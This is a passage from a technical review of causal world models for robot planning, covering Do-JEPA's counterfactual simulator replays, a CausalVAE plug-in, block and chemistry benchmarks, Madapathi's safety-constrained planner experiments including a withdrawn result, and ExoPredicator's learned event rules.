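Do-JEPA instead changes the action in a simulator. Resani and Shi save the simulator's complete state, including its random-number generator, and run it forward twice, once with the action of interest and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. In the blocks example, the result would be 1.3 with the hand at 2 and 0.3 with the hand at 0. Both runs include the same disturbance of 0.3, so subtracting one result from the other cancels it and leaves 1.0, the exact effect of the action on that occasion.

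If the noise has variance 1, the difference between two separate trials still averages 1.0 but has a standard deviation of about 1.4. An experimenter would need 200 trials of each action to reduce the standard error of the average difference to 0.1, whereas a single replayed pair gives a more precise estimate.

The basic training loss is

‖Δẑ − Δz‖²

where Δz is the difference between the two true latent futures and Δẑ the difference between the model's predictions for them. Once trained, the model receives only past observations and an action. It never infers the noise of a past event, so it learns from counterfactual pairs but makes interventional predictions.

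#### Finding what an action touches

Resani and Shi first tested whether pairs can show which object an action directly affects. In their synthetic system, four objects form a ring and each influences the next. Three other variables have no physical role, but a hidden cause makes them vary with the action during training. The action is an impulse at an imprecise location and does not specify which object it targets.

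A common approach is to force the action to enter the model through a single slot. A model restricted this way used only one slot, but it picked one of the three irrelevant variables in every test case, so its accuracy at finding the right target was 0%. Adding the effect loss didn't help, because the model could pass the effect from the wrong slot to wherever it was needed. Adding a further loss, which trains the model on which object responded first in each pair, raised accuracy to 99.95%. A setting that sharpens the choice of slot also changed between these two runs, so the loss may not explain all of the improvement. In an easier version of the system, with three objects, every variant found the right object whenever the choice was restricted to objects.

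Ordinary error measures did not reveal the problem. The model with the lowest prediction and effect errors had no representation of where the action entered.

#### Edges lost between frames

The order in which objects respond can also reveal the causal arrows. If the second object starts to respond one step after the first, that suggests an arrow from the first to the second. When trained on labels based on this order, the model recovered exactly the four arrows of the ring in all three runs. Without the labels, it left almost all connections open.

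This works only if the recording is fast enough. If a camera records the blocks only at every second step, the next frame after the hand starts moving shows both blocks in motion, the first at 1 and the second at 0.6. The true chain, in which the hand moves the first block and the first block moves the second, fits these frames, but so does a fork in which the hand moves both blocks directly, with the rule K = 0.3H for the second. The two graphs give different predictions for what happens when someone holds the first block still.

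Resani and Shi measured the loss with a ring of six objects, hiding more and more of the four stages of propagation between two frames.

| Stages per frame | Score for direct arrows (F1) | Score for indirect influence (F1) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.0105 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.935 | 0.0103 |
| 3 | 0.502 | 0.992 | 0.0105 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.894 | 0.0104 |

With slow sampling, the model still learned which objects an action eventually affects, but it no longer learned the route the effect takes to reach them. Its prediction error stayed the same. The route may not matter for a planner that only needs the state at the next frame, but it does matter if the robot can block it.

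#### Better effects, worse forecasts

For prediction from images, the important comparison is with a control model that trains on both runs of every pair but never takes their difference. In one test, on PushT with Causal-JEPA's own slots, Do-JEPA had 30% lower prediction error and 12% lower effect error than a reimplementation of object hiding, but the control had lower error than Do-JEPA on both measures. Most of the advantage over object hiding therefore came from the additional simulated data, which any model can use, with or without a graph.

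The effect loss did better when Resani and Shi applied it to LeWorldModel. After fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs from PushT, the error in predicted effects, measured in latent units, was 28.4% lower than the control's. Measured as movement of the block, the error was about 7% lower on actions like those in training but 3% higher on randomly drawn actions that moved the block. When Resani and Shi trained and tested on natural sequences of expert actions, the physical error fell by 13.5%.

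The researchers trained the models from scratch in CausalWorld, where a robot finger pushes a block, and then varied the procedure. The table gives the change in error relative to the control, averaged over three independently generated datasets. The last column covers tests with a heavier block and different friction.

| Use of the effect loss | Ordinary prediction error | Effect error, familiar physics | Effect error, changed physics |
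|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, full weight | +52% | −9% | −20% |
| From scratch, quarter weight | +10% | −9% | −13% |
| Fine-tuning a trained model | −4% to +2% | −8% | −13% |

With the loss on differences at full weight, the error in the block's predicted position on familiar physics rose from 15.1 to 22.8 mm, while the error in the effect of the action fell only from 8.8 to 8.0 mm. This may be partly because the loss ignores any mistake that both predictions share. For example, a model that predicts speeds of 1.8 and 0.8 for the first block gets the effect of the hand exactly right but both speeds wrong. Starting from a model that already predicts well avoids this loss of accuracy.

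#### No gain in planning

Better effects did not lead to better plans. Fine-tuning the whole of LeWorldModel with the effect loss cut its success on PushT from 94% to 54%, and fine-tuning without that loss cut it to 58%, so retraining on the pairs did most of the damage. The remedy was to leave the original predictor untouched and add a small correction:

new prediction = original prediction + g(a) − g(no action)

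Here g is a small trained map applied to the predictor's internal features. The correction is zero when the robot does nothing, and a further penalty keeps five-step rollouts close to the original ones. With this correction, the planner succeeded in 87.7% of 600 trials, compared with 87.8% for the original, and a statistical test placed the difference within 3 points. The reduction in effect error also shrank, to 2.5% on natural actions. One discarded version made almost the same one-step predictions as the original, but its planning success rate was 10 points lower, consistent with Cheung and He's finding that one-step error is a poor predictor of planning performance.

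### Why real trials cannot supply exact pairs

A robot can push a block, put it back and push it differently, but the disturbance will be different on the second push and the block will not start in quite the same place. The difference between the two results is the sum of the effect of the action, the difference between the disturbances and the error in resetting the scene.

Repeating a test push and a reference push averages out random variation and leaves the average difference between their effects, which is what a planner needs. Repetition cannot recover the effect on one particular occasion, because causal models that disagree about a single occasion can predict the same results over repeated trials. It also doesn't remove systematic errors. If the robot always makes the reference push second, on a surface that the first push has polished, the comparison stays biased however many times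 the robot repeats the pair. Choosing the order at random removes that bias.

Replaying an action exactly requires care even in a simulator. An early version of Resani and Shi's PushT environment restored the positions of the bodies but not the solver's stored contact information, so replays of the same action gave different results. They had to rebuild the replay procedure before the runs matched. They list the need for a restorable simulator as a limitation and suggest approximate pairs from real trials as future work.

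### Adding a causal module to an existing model

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit causal graph to existing predictive models. CausalVAE is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into random latent variables and reconstructs the input from them. It also learns a loop-free causal graph among those variables. The module sits between the model's encoder and predictor. The method trains the ordinary model first, then the module with everything else frozen, and then the predictor again on a mixture of the original latent state and the module's output.

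The tests change one variable of the simulator's state, such as the position of one of three bodies that attract each other by gravity, and simulate the next image. The model has to pick this image from a set of candidates. Because the tests start from a known state and don't require inferring past disturbances, they are mainly tests of interventions on the state, in the terms used here.

Ding and colleagues added the module to eight models in each of four simulated environments. In the three-body environment, the average share of correct first choices rose from 12.4% to 23.7%. Two models reached the highest score, 41.0%, from 11.0% and 10.5%, and one model did not improve. Across all 32 combinations of model and environment, the score rose in 21, stayed the same in one and fell in ten. The published table leaves the change column blank where the score fell, including for a drop from 52.6%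 to 35.9% in the chemical environment.

The cost to ordinary prediction is uneven. Ding and colleagues describe it as competitive, and for most models one-step accuracy hardly changed. Some models suffered badly:

| Environment and model | Steps ahead | Without module | With module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, modular (contrastive) | 1 | 99.5% | 16.0% |
| Chemical, variational autoencoder (likelihood) | 10 | 78.2% | 25.3% |
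| 2D shapes, variational autoencoder (contrastive) | 5 | 20.3% | 1.8% |
| 2D shapes, graph network (contrastive) | 10 | 96.1% | 86.0% |

The gains are also hard to attribute to the graph. In a breakdown for one graph network with the three bodies, the full method ranked the correct counterfactual image first in 31.0% of cases, compared with 11.5% for the original model. A version trained the same way but with the causal module bypassed scored 27.7%, so the training procedure accounts for most of the improvement. In the main comparison, the same network with the module scored only 15.0%. The paired runs use a single random seed, and the gap between 31.0% and 15.0% for the same method suggests that many of the smaller gains could be noise.

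The mean reciprocal rank in the same breakdown barely changed, from 0.53 for the original model to 0.52 with the module. This measure gives a model 1 for ranking the right image first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Since the original model ranked the right image first only 11.5% of the time, a score of 0.53 means that it nearly always ranked it second, perhaps behind the image of what really happened. With the module, the model ranked the right image first more often, but when it missed, it ranked the image lower than the original model did.

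Ding and colleagues also compare the learned graph with the slopes of the true equations of motion and find similar patterns of influence. The match cannot be exact because velocity affects position and gravity makes position affect velocity, forming a loop that the module's graph cannot contain.

The module also depends on labels. In the second stage, a loss ties the latent variables to the simulator's true state, and the proof that the graph is identifiable assumes that this loss has already fixed what each variable means. Without this loss, one-step prediction accuracy with the three bodies fell from 91% to 9%. A robot with only a camera would need another source for those labels.

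## Planning with and without a graph in controlled simulations

The planning results for Do-JEPA and Causal-JEPA do not show whether a causal graph would help a planner. A direct test changes only the model and keeps the task and planner the same. Researchers have run such tests mainly in small simulated worlds, where they know the true graph and can use the simulator as a perfect model for the planner.

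### Blocks and chemicals

*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) provides an early set of these worlds. Its block world is the grid of weighted blocks whose stated graph Wang and colleagues later corrected, and its chemistry world works like the chemical environment in the CDL experiments. The experimenter chooses the graph, the number of objects and how random the colour changes are.

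Ke and colleagues compared three designs, all trained on images. Monolithic models compress the whole image into one vector and predict the next vector with one network. The graph network and the modular model keep a separate vector for each object. The graph network computes the objects' effects on one another pair by pair, while the modular model gives each object its own network, which takes the vectors of all the others as input. None of the three learns which arrows exist. Even the modular model is dense in the sense used here, because any object may affect any other, so the study tests separate mechanisms without a sparse graph.

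In the main prediction test, the model predicts the latent state ten actions ahead. The prediction counts as correct if no state in a large reference set is closer to the encoding of the actual outcome than the prediction is. For planning, the agent predicts the result of every possible action, scores each result with a small network trained to estimate the distance to a target arrangement, and takes the action with the best score. The researchers created the targets by applying ten random actions to the starting arrangement. The same one-step planner reached 98% of the block targets when it used the true distances instead of the network's estimates.

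The table shows some of the block-world results. In the "shade" version, darker blocks are heavier. In the "shape" version, a block's shape also indicates its rank by weight.

| World | Model | Correct ten-step rankings | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks, shade | Modular | 90.6% | 7% |
| | Graph network | 72.1% | 66% |
| 5 blocks, shade | Modular | 52.4% | 1% |
| | Graph network | 50.1% | 0% |
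| 3 blocks, shape | Modular | 66.1% | 70% |
| | Monolithic autoencoder | 90.6% | 18% |
| 5 blocks, shape | Modular | 93.4% | 63% |
| | Graph network | 88.8% | 68% |
| | Monolithic autoencoder | 72.0% | 3% |

The modular model's score in the shade version fell from over 90% with three blocks to about 50% with five. The number of blocks cannot be the whole cause, because the same model scored 93.4% with five blocks in the shape version. Actions refer to blocks by weight, such as "the heaviest block" or "the second heaviest", so the model has to work out from the image which block will move. This may explain the difference, because a fixed shape makes that block easy to identify.

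Models with good ranking scores often had little success in planning. With three blocks in the shade version, the modular model had the best ranking score but reached only 7% of the targets. The graph network had a lower ranking score and reached far more targets, though its success rate varied widely between training runs (standard deviation of 43 points). With three blocks in the shape version, the autoencoder had a better ranking score than the modular model, but the modular model reached almost four times as many targets.

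Ke and colleagues found one reason why models in the chemistry world ranked outcomes almost perfectly but planned badly. The researchers had placed the objects at random in each episode, so hardly any other state in the reference set had the same layout. A network could therefore pick out the right outcome from the objects' positions and shapes without learning any arrows in the causal graph. When they kept the positions the same in every episode, the ranking scores fell sharply.

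With fixed positions and five objects, the modular model reached 70% of the ten-step targets when the graph was a collider, compared with 48% for the autoencoder. On a chain the scores were 24% and 23%, and on a full graph 29% and 24%. The modular model's lead in these figures is largest on the collider, the simplest graph, although Ke and colleagues conclude that modularity helps most with complex graphs. Randomness in the colour changes limits every score here. On the chain, repeating the actions that had produced the target succeeded only 38% of the time.

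Later experiments with CDL did include a learned graph, and CDL learned lifting and stacking fastest. But CDL also gave its planner fewer variables, so those results do not isolate the effect of better predictions.

### A planner that rejects unsafe actions

Madapathi set out to separate the possible sources of a graph's advantage. The worlds are seven random causal graphs, five with 10 variables and 8 to 15 arrows, and two with 20 variables and 56 and 66 arrows. Each variable follows the rule

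x′ᵢ = tanh(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ) + noise

where Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from j to i, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The models see every variable, with a little measurement noise. They learn from 10,000 time steps. At each step there is an even chance that an action sets one randomly chosen variable to a value between −1.5 and 1.5.

In the test, the agent has to raise one variable, the goal, without letting another, the safety variable, reach a limit in the next three steps. It receives six candidate actions and proceeds as follows:

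1. Use the model to simulate each action for three steps.
2. Discard every action for which the safety variable is predicted to reach its limit.
3. Of the remaining actions, choose the one with the best predicted goal value.
4. If no action remains, do nothing.

The safety variable is always the one with the most ancestors in the true graph (4 to 16), so the model has to follow an action's effects through other variables. In a quarter of the 300 episodes, every candidate is unsafe and doing nothing is correct.

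Some graphs are harder than others, so Madapathi measures safety with an excess violation rate, scaled between two reference planners. A planner that uses the true equations without noise scores 0, and one that assumes actions change nothing scores 1. On one of the 10-variable graphs, they broke the safety rule in 3.7% and 37.7% of episodes, respectively. The graph-structured model broke it in 7.6%, so its excess violation rate is (7.6 − 3.7)/(37.7 − 3.7) = 0.11.

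The graph-structured model has a small network for each variable and learns the graph's edges with a sparsity penalty. When an action sets a variable, the model replaces that variable's mechanism with the chosen value. The three unstructured models are a feed-forward network, a recurrent network in the style of Dreamer, and a small transformer. They receive the action as an ordinary input and have to learn its effects. The study has 408 training runs, including all variants and ablations.

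The competing models start with a disadvantage unrelated to graphs. Their input contains a 0 for every variable that the action leaves alone, so setting a variable to a value near 0 looks almost the same as not touching it. Madapathi removes this disadvantage with a "do-wrapper", which applies the action outside the network. To predict the effect of setting the first block's speed, B, to 1 in the blocks example, the wrapper runs the network with no action to get the next state, replaces B with 1 and feeds the edited state back in. The network then only has to predict that the second block will move at 0.6, using the contact rule it has learned. The wrapper is exactly right in these worlds because an action affects other variables only from the following step onwards.

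### Results with observed variables

The table gives the excess violation rate, where lower is safer. "One" and "two" refer to the number of variables each candidate action sets. Actions that set two variables never occurred in training.

| Model | 10 variables, one | 10 variables, two | 20 variables, one | 20 variables, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph over observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
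| Feed-forward | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Feed-forward, wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Recurrent | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Recurrent, wrapper | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Transformer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Transformer, wrapper | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Graph over latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Graph over latent variables, wrapper | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

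When its factors were the observed variables, the graph-structured model had the lowest score in every column. On the 10-variable graphs, it reached the goal in 73% of episodes, and no planner could safely exceed 75%, so its low scores did not come from refusing to act. It recovered all five 10-variable graphs exactly. On the larger graphs, it missed two to four arrows and added none.

The graph-structured model's lead is better supported for two-variable actions than for one-variable actions. With two-variable actions, it beat the strongest rival in 13 of 15 runs with 10 variables and in 5 of 6 with 20. With one-variable actions and 10 variables, the difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, since the graph-structured model was safer than the best rival in only 8 of 15 paired runs. With 20 variables, the gap between 0.41 and 0.53 is larger but no more certain. The average paired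 difference is 0.11 with a standard error of 0.12, and the graph-structured model was safer in four of six runs.

The result is more consistent for prediction. Madapathi measured the error of three-step rollouts against the true, noise-free outcome, and the graph-structured model had the lower error in all 396 paired comparisons. These comparisons are not all independent, because they come from 33 trained graph-structured models, each compared with three rival models, with and without the wrapper, on both kinds of action. The margin is also small when the rival models have the wrapper, with squared errors of 0.009 against 0.011 for 10 variables and 0.032 against 0.036 for 20.

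On the 20-variable graphs, the wrapper alone closed 50–70% of the gap between the competing models and the graph-structured model. A designer who knows which variables an action sets can get this part of the benefit without a graph.

### Reusing mechanisms for new combinations of actions

The best evidence for modularity comes from actions that set two variables. The graph-structured model learned from actions that set one variable at a time. To predict an action that sets two, it replaces two mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. With 10 variables, its excess violation rate was 0.18, compared with 0.28 for the best other model with the wrapper and 0.40 for the best one without it.

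The wrapper also handles two-variable actions correctly, so the remaining gap must come from what happens after the action, probably from unfamiliar combinations of inputs. In the 10-variable graphs, a variable has between 0.8 and 1.5 parents on average, so two variables that have just been set are seldom parents of the same variable. Each mechanism therefore usually receives at most one unusual value, as it did in training. A dense network takes all ten values as input, and its training data included no states in which two of them had just been set.

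If both variables do feed into the same mechanism, however, the graph-structured model has to extrapolate like any other network. This should happen more often in the 20-variable graphs, where variables have about three parents each.

### The same structure over learned variables

Madapathi also trained a version that puts an encoder in front of the mechanisms and learns its own factors. In its basic form, this version was the worst planner. An action on observed variable 3 sets latent coordinate 3, but nothing in training makes that coordinate represent variable 3. In the earlier example of two blocks seen by a camera, this is like trying to move the first block and changing the rotated variable u instead.

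The fault was hard to see in one-step prediction error. On the 10-variable graphs, the latent version's one-step error was 0.033, compared with 0.030 for the version with observed variables, because the decoder can learn to reproduce the effects of familiar actions. Over three steps, its error was more than three times as large. The learned graphs had an average SHD of 7.9 with 10 variables and 62 with 20 variables. The 20-variable graphs therefore had about as many errors as arrows.

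With the wrapper, which applies the action to the decoded observation, the latent version became about as safe as the unstructured models on the small graphs but remained less safe on the large ones. Its poor safety therefore came partly from the misdirected action and partly from sparse mechanisms over the wrong variables. Removing the sparsity penalty cut its excess violations on the small graphs from 0.68 to 0.35.

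### Which ingredients mattered

The next table changes one component of the version with observed variables at a time.

| Version | 10 variables, one | 10 variables, two | 20 variables, one | 20 variables, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Learns the effect of setting a variable | 0.26 | 0.19 | – | – |
| No sparsity penalty | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| True graph supplied | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
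| Trained with counterfactual pairs | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

When an action sets a variable, the standard model overwrites the variable's value directly. The alternative passes the chosen value to the variable's network, cuts off input from the variable's parents, and lets the network learn to output that value. The scores barely changed, so once an action reaches the right variable, it makes little difference whether a rule or a trained network sets the value.

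Without the sparsity penalty, the model keeps every arrow but still has one network per variable. In the two columns with 10 variables, it scores 0.30 and 0.27, almost the same as the feed-forward rival with the wrapper (0.31 and 0.28). With 20 variables and two-variable actions, it scores 0.53 and the rival 0.54. In these three columns, nearly all of the full model's lead over that rival therefore comes from leaving arrows out. The exception is the fourth column, with 20 variables and one-variable actions, where the version with every arrow scores 0.44 and the best rival 0.53.

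Supplying the true graph helped only a little, mostly by restoring the few arrows missing from the learned 20-variable graphs. Even with the true graph, the planner performed much worse than the reference planner, which uses the true equations. Both planners start from the same noisy observation, so the remaining gap comes mainly from errors in the learned mechanisms. Madapathi suggests that planners should account for their own uncertainty, which this planner does not do.

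The counterfactual pairs repeat each transition with a different action and the same noise, much like Do-JEPA's replays. They helped the graph-structured model with 20 variables but not with 10. They did not make the unstructured models, which received the same pairs, any safer. Madapathi argues that a model that infers the noise can use a pair to learn about the underlying mechanism, while other models can use it only as one more transition.

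One result weakens the case for graphs. A model with learned latent variables, counterfactual pairs and no sparsity penalty had the study's lowest excess violation rate for one-variable actions, 0.20 with 10 variables, compared with 0.24 for the model with the true graph. For two-variable actions, its rate was also 0.20, slightly worse than the standard model's 0.18. The first model still had a separate mechanism for each latent variable, but every mechanism could use every input. Madapathi did not test it with 20 variables.

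The graph-structured model kept its lead when trained on less data. On the three graphs used for this test, it predicted better with 2,000 steps of training data than any rival did with 10,000. At 500 steps, its excess violations on two-variable actions were 0.29, against 0.48 for the best rival without the wrapper. The learned graph was still full at that point, so this lead must come from the model's separate mechanisms and correct handling of actions.

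### The 36-fold improvement

An earlier version of *Outcome-Aware Agents* reported a much larger difference, with the graph-structured model breaking the safety rule in 0.5% of cases and a transformer in 18%. Madapathi re-ran the experiment, found two faults and withdrew the claim.

The model had learned an empty graph. Its structural Hamming distance (SHD) on the 10-variable graph was 8, which the earlier version presented as a sign of accurate learning. The true graph has 8 arrows, so an empty graph also scores 8. In every run on all five types of graph that Madapathi re-tested, the SHD equalled the number of true arrows.

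Several design choices had together erased the arrows. Each arrow's score started exactly at the cut-off for keeping it, and two penalties pushed the scores down. One of them penalized loops, which cannot occur when all arrows run forward in time. The mask also only weakened an input during training instead of removing it. If an input arrives at a tenth of its strength, the network can multiply it by ten, so weakening an arrow barely increases prediction error until the final cut-off deletes it.

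A model without arrows predicts from the action alone. The task did not reveal this because every candidate action set either the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a model only had to predict that a variable set to 2 would be about 2. The transformer failed because the unsafe values lay between 1.6 and 2.5, while the training values never exceeded 1.5. When Madapathi moved the limits inside the training range, the transformer's violations fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

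Two other competing models had also looked unsafe because the test used their latent coordinates in place of the observed variables. When the test used their decoded predictions, they had no violations. Comparing the supposedly causal model with one given a deliberately empty graph would have revealed the problem at the start, because the two would have performed equally well.

### Objects learned from pixels

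All of Madapathi's successful models receive predefined variables. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, start from camera images. Their agent, STICA, divides each image into five slots and a fixed background, and a transformer predicts the next state of every slot. A policy then learns from rollouts of this model, as in Dreamer. The policy network estimates the probability that each slot's object matters for the decision and uses it to scale the attention that the slot receives. Nishimoto and Matsubara call this kind of dependence between parts of the network's input "causality", and they state that they do not mean causal inference.

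They tested STICA on eight tasks from Safety Gym, a simulated 3D environment that a robot sees from its own viewpoint. In half of the tasks, the robot must reach a marked area among obstacles. In the others, it must press the right button among several similar ones while other objects move about. Safety Gym was designed to study safety, but the researchers scored only reward. The table averages their results, each from three training runs, over the four tasks of each kind. TWM, the transformer world model from which they built STICA, represents the whole scene at once.

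| Agent | Reaching an area | Pressing a button | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| STICA | 15.7 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| DreamerV3 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 10.2 |
| TWM | 13.2 | 3.6 | 8.4 |

STICA's overall lead over DreamerV3 comes entirely from the button tasks, where the agent has to tell one object from others like it. Results on a second benchmark follow a similar pattern. STICA pushed a particular block to a goal in 33% of trials, against 16% for DreamerV3. But when it only had to touch the right object, it scored 74%, against 73% for TWM.

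Most of this gain comes from how the agent chooses actions, not from better predictions. Nishimoto and Matsubara removed STICA's parts one at a time on two of the button tasks. Replacing TWM's single scene vector with slots, while keeping TWM's policy, improved the results only marginally. Giving the policy and value networks access to the separate objects helped noticeably, and the scaled attention helped substantially. STICA's dynamics model has no sparse graph, since any slot can influence any other. The experiment therefore supports dividing a scene into objects for choosing actions, a different benefit from the one Madapathi measured.

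*CausalDreamer* (2026) tests a pretrained world model that was trained further to divide its latent state into separate factors. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1, the resulting model averaged 0.199 across ten simulated tasks, compared with 0.175 for the original pretrained model and 0.167 for a control with the same amount of further training. Extra training alone therefore does not explain the gain, which was small and varied by task. The score rose from 0.120 to 0.172 on catching a ball in a cup but fell from 0.524 to 0.398 on navigating a maze.

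### From matched worlds to robots

Madapathi's simulated worlds follow the same kind of equation that the graph-structured model assumes, with additive noise and a one-step delay between cause and effect. The variables are observed and the targets of actions are known. Madapathi calls this the setting most favourable to the model. The results therefore show what a correct kind of graph can contribute when the other conditions are also favourable. A robot's situation differs from these worlds in ways that directly affect the size of the benefit.

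The random graphs contain only 9% to 17% of the possible arrows between different variables, whereas at least 81% of the possible influences were active at some point in the robot-control tasks that Pandaram and colleagues examined. Most of the lead in Madapathi's experiments came from leaving arrows out, so a fixed graph over the joints of one body can help much less. Madapathi's graphs also never change with the state, so the experiments do not test local graphs.

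The arrow counts also suggest that no variable in these worlds influences its own next value. If an action sets a variable to 1, that value doesn't carry over to the next step, when the variable depends on its parents again. By contrast, a block on a table stays where someone put it, and CDL's proof relies on that kind of persistence.

Actions in the synthetic worlds also differ from a robot's. They can set any variable to any value, whereas a robot sets only its motor commands, and the dynamics determine everything else. The designer already knows which motor receives which command, so the wrapper would add little. Reuse of mechanisms carries over best when the new combination involves separate parts of the scene, such as two arms pushing two blocks that the robot has previously pushed one at a time. If both arms push the same block, a single mechanism must handle both forces at once, which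 it was never trained to do.

A pushing experiment in *Modeling What Changes* (Thakkar, Shah and Gote, 2026) shows that contact makes the mechanisms themselves hard to learn. The sparse model predicts which blocks on a simulated table will move, predicts the change only for those, and copies the rest. A dense network predicts the positions of all blocks at once. The sparse model's overall error was 2.5 to 4.6 times lower than the dense network's, but almost all of the improvement came from leaving still blocks alone. With five blocks, its error was 0.104, compared with 0.107 for a rule that nothing ever moves. On the blocks that did move, it was hardly better than that rule.

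Thakkar and colleagues then used each model in the same CEM planner to push one of three blocks to a goal. The planner succeeded every time with the true simulator and never with either learned model. It kept evaluating states unlike those in the training data, where the dense model predicted motion without contact and the sparse one predicted no motion. The team added contact information to the sparse model's inputs and retrained both models on more varied data.

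| Model inside the planner | Success |
|---|---|
| True simulator | 100% |
| Sparse model, retrained | 23% |
| Dense model, retrained | 0% |
| No model, random actions | 15% |

The sparse model beat the dense one with each of three training seeds, but with its worst seed it only matched random actions. The dense model predicted absolute positions while the sparse one predicted changes in position, which may explain part of the gap. Telling the sparse model exactly which blocks would move did not reduce its errors on those blocks, so identifying the affected blocks correctly was not enough.

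Madapathi's planner is also less easily misled by its model's errors than CEM. It compares six given actions, all with values inside the training range, while CEM searches through hundreds of sequences. An advantage that appears with six candidates might shrink or grow under such a search, and the synthetic experiments do not test this.

CADY, which keeps a probability for every arrow, comes closest to a test on hardware. In simulation, Murillo-González and colleagues froze one of the robot's sensor readings partway through each trial. CADY's performance fell by 1.6 percentage points less than that of PETS, the ensemble of dense networks, on balancing a pole, and by 6.1 points less on pushing an object. They also changed how strongly a wheeled robot responded to its commands, without giving CADY this information. Its one-step error rose by 0.010 when the change affected turning and by 0.016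 when it affected forward speed. This fits the graph, in which a turning command influences only the next heading, while a speed command influences both position coordinates.

The wheeled robot's model has only three state variables and two commands, and its equations are in textbooks, so there was little causal structure to discover. Murillo-González and colleagues also ran the model, trained only in simulation, on a real vehicle outdoors. They present these runs as demonstrations, without reporting success rates or running PETS on the same vehicle.

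## Graphs of objects and events for long tasks

Madapathi's planner planned three steps ahead, and LeWorldModel's planned 25. Boiling a jug of water takes a simulated robot about 250 time steps, most of which it spends moving its arm or waiting. A plan for the task needs only about ten events, such as the jug becoming full and the burner coming on. Some researchers therefore build causal models whose variables are facts like "the burner is on" instead of joint angles, and whose arrows run from one event to a later one.

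### Facts, processes and delays

*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) learns such a model for a simulated robot arm. It describes the world with predicates, short programs that take one or more objects and return true or false. For example, JugAtBurner checks whether a given jug is on a given burner. The abstract state is the list of all facts that currently hold.

Rules called causal processes change the abstract state. Each process has:

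- the facts that trigger it
- the facts that must stay true until it finishes
- its effect, meaning the facts it makes true or false
- a strength W, which determines how reliably the effect follows
- a probability distribution over the delay before the effect

The robot's own skills, such as switching on a burner, are endogenous processes. Exogenous processes, such as water heating, unfold by themselves once their conditions hold, even if the robot created those conditions. (Most work on causality uses "exogenous" differently, for variables with no causes inside the model.)

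This still has the basic form of a structural causal model. Each fact is a variable, its parents are the facts that appear in the conditions of the processes that can change it, and those processes make up its mechanism. But a process here can take up to 300 time steps, while an arrow in CDL's graph always spans one.

Suppose that a fact is false and the effect of one process is due. The model then makes the fact true with probability

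e^W / (e^W + e^F)

where F is the learned tendency of facts to stay as they are. With W = 8 and F = 5, the probability is 95%. If no effect is due, it is 1/(1 + e^F), or 0.7%.

A planner can use this model to jump from one change in the abstract state to the next. For the jug of water, it makes 11 successive predictions instead of about 250, so there are fewer steps at which errors can build up. In a poster on the project, Liang and colleagues argue that models such as Dreamer and JEPAs are hard to plan with because they lack this abstraction over time. Liang and colleagues learn their symbolic model from data because, they say, hand-written ones are hard to build and unreliable when wrong.

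### From a demonstration to a plan

In the environment called Boil, the robot must fill a jug at a tap and heat it on a burner without spilling any water. It starts with skills for picking up, placing and switching things on and off, and with 12 predicates, including FaucetOn, JugAtBurner and the goal, HumanHappy. It has no predicates for full jugs or hot water, and no rules for what fills a jug or heats it. Learning starts from one or two demonstrations:

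1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the demonstration and proposes new predicates, which it writes as Python code. A search adds them one at a time and keeps the useful ones. In Boil, the agent ended up with JugIsFull, JugIsHot and NotSpilling.
2. The system cuts the recording wherever a fact changes and sets aside the changes that the robot's own skills explain.
3. It groups the remaining changes by the fact that changed. For each group, it lists the facts that were true before every such change.
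4. The language model proposes a few plausible sets of conditions from that list.
5. The system scores each set by log p(data | conditions) + log p(conditions) and keeps the best.

The second term in the score favours short lists of conditions. Suppose that whenever the jug filled, the tap was on, the jug was under it and the robot's hand was empty. A rule that requires only a running tap fits the data badly, because it predicts that jugs on the table fill too. A rule that requires all three conditions fits well, but a rule that leaves out the empty hand also fits well and scores better because it is shorter.

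The first term is hard to compute because the data record when a jug became full but not which earlier trigger caused it, and there are too many possible combinations of timings to sum over. The system therefore uses variational inference, which fits an approximate distribution over the arrival time of each effect and maximises a lower bound on the probability of the data. This also gives the strengths and delays.

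Liang and colleagues print the rules that one agent learned:

| Event | Conditions | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Jug becomes full | tap on, jug under tap | 33 |
| Water becomes hot | burner on, jug on burner, jug full | 18 |
| Water spills | tap on, no jug under tap, nothing spilled yet | 1 |
| Human is happy | tap and burner off, hand empty, jug full and hot, nothing spilled | 6 |

The planner uses A* search, which extends the most promising partial plans first. It judges a partial plan by estimating how many more skills the robot will need, with the simplifying assumption that no effect undoes a fact. Events that happen by themselves add nothing to this estimate. For one jug, a plan that follows from the rules is to pick up the jug, place it under the tap, turn on the tap, wait until the jug is full, turn off the tap, pick up the jug, place it on the burner, turn on the burner,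 wait until the water is hot, turn off the burner and wait for the human to be happy. The learned delays add up to about 250 steps, not counting the time to place the jug under the tap.

The delays also let the planner schedule overlapping tasks. Turning on the burner takes the robot about 32 steps and filling the jug takes 33, so the robot could turn on the burner while the jug fills.

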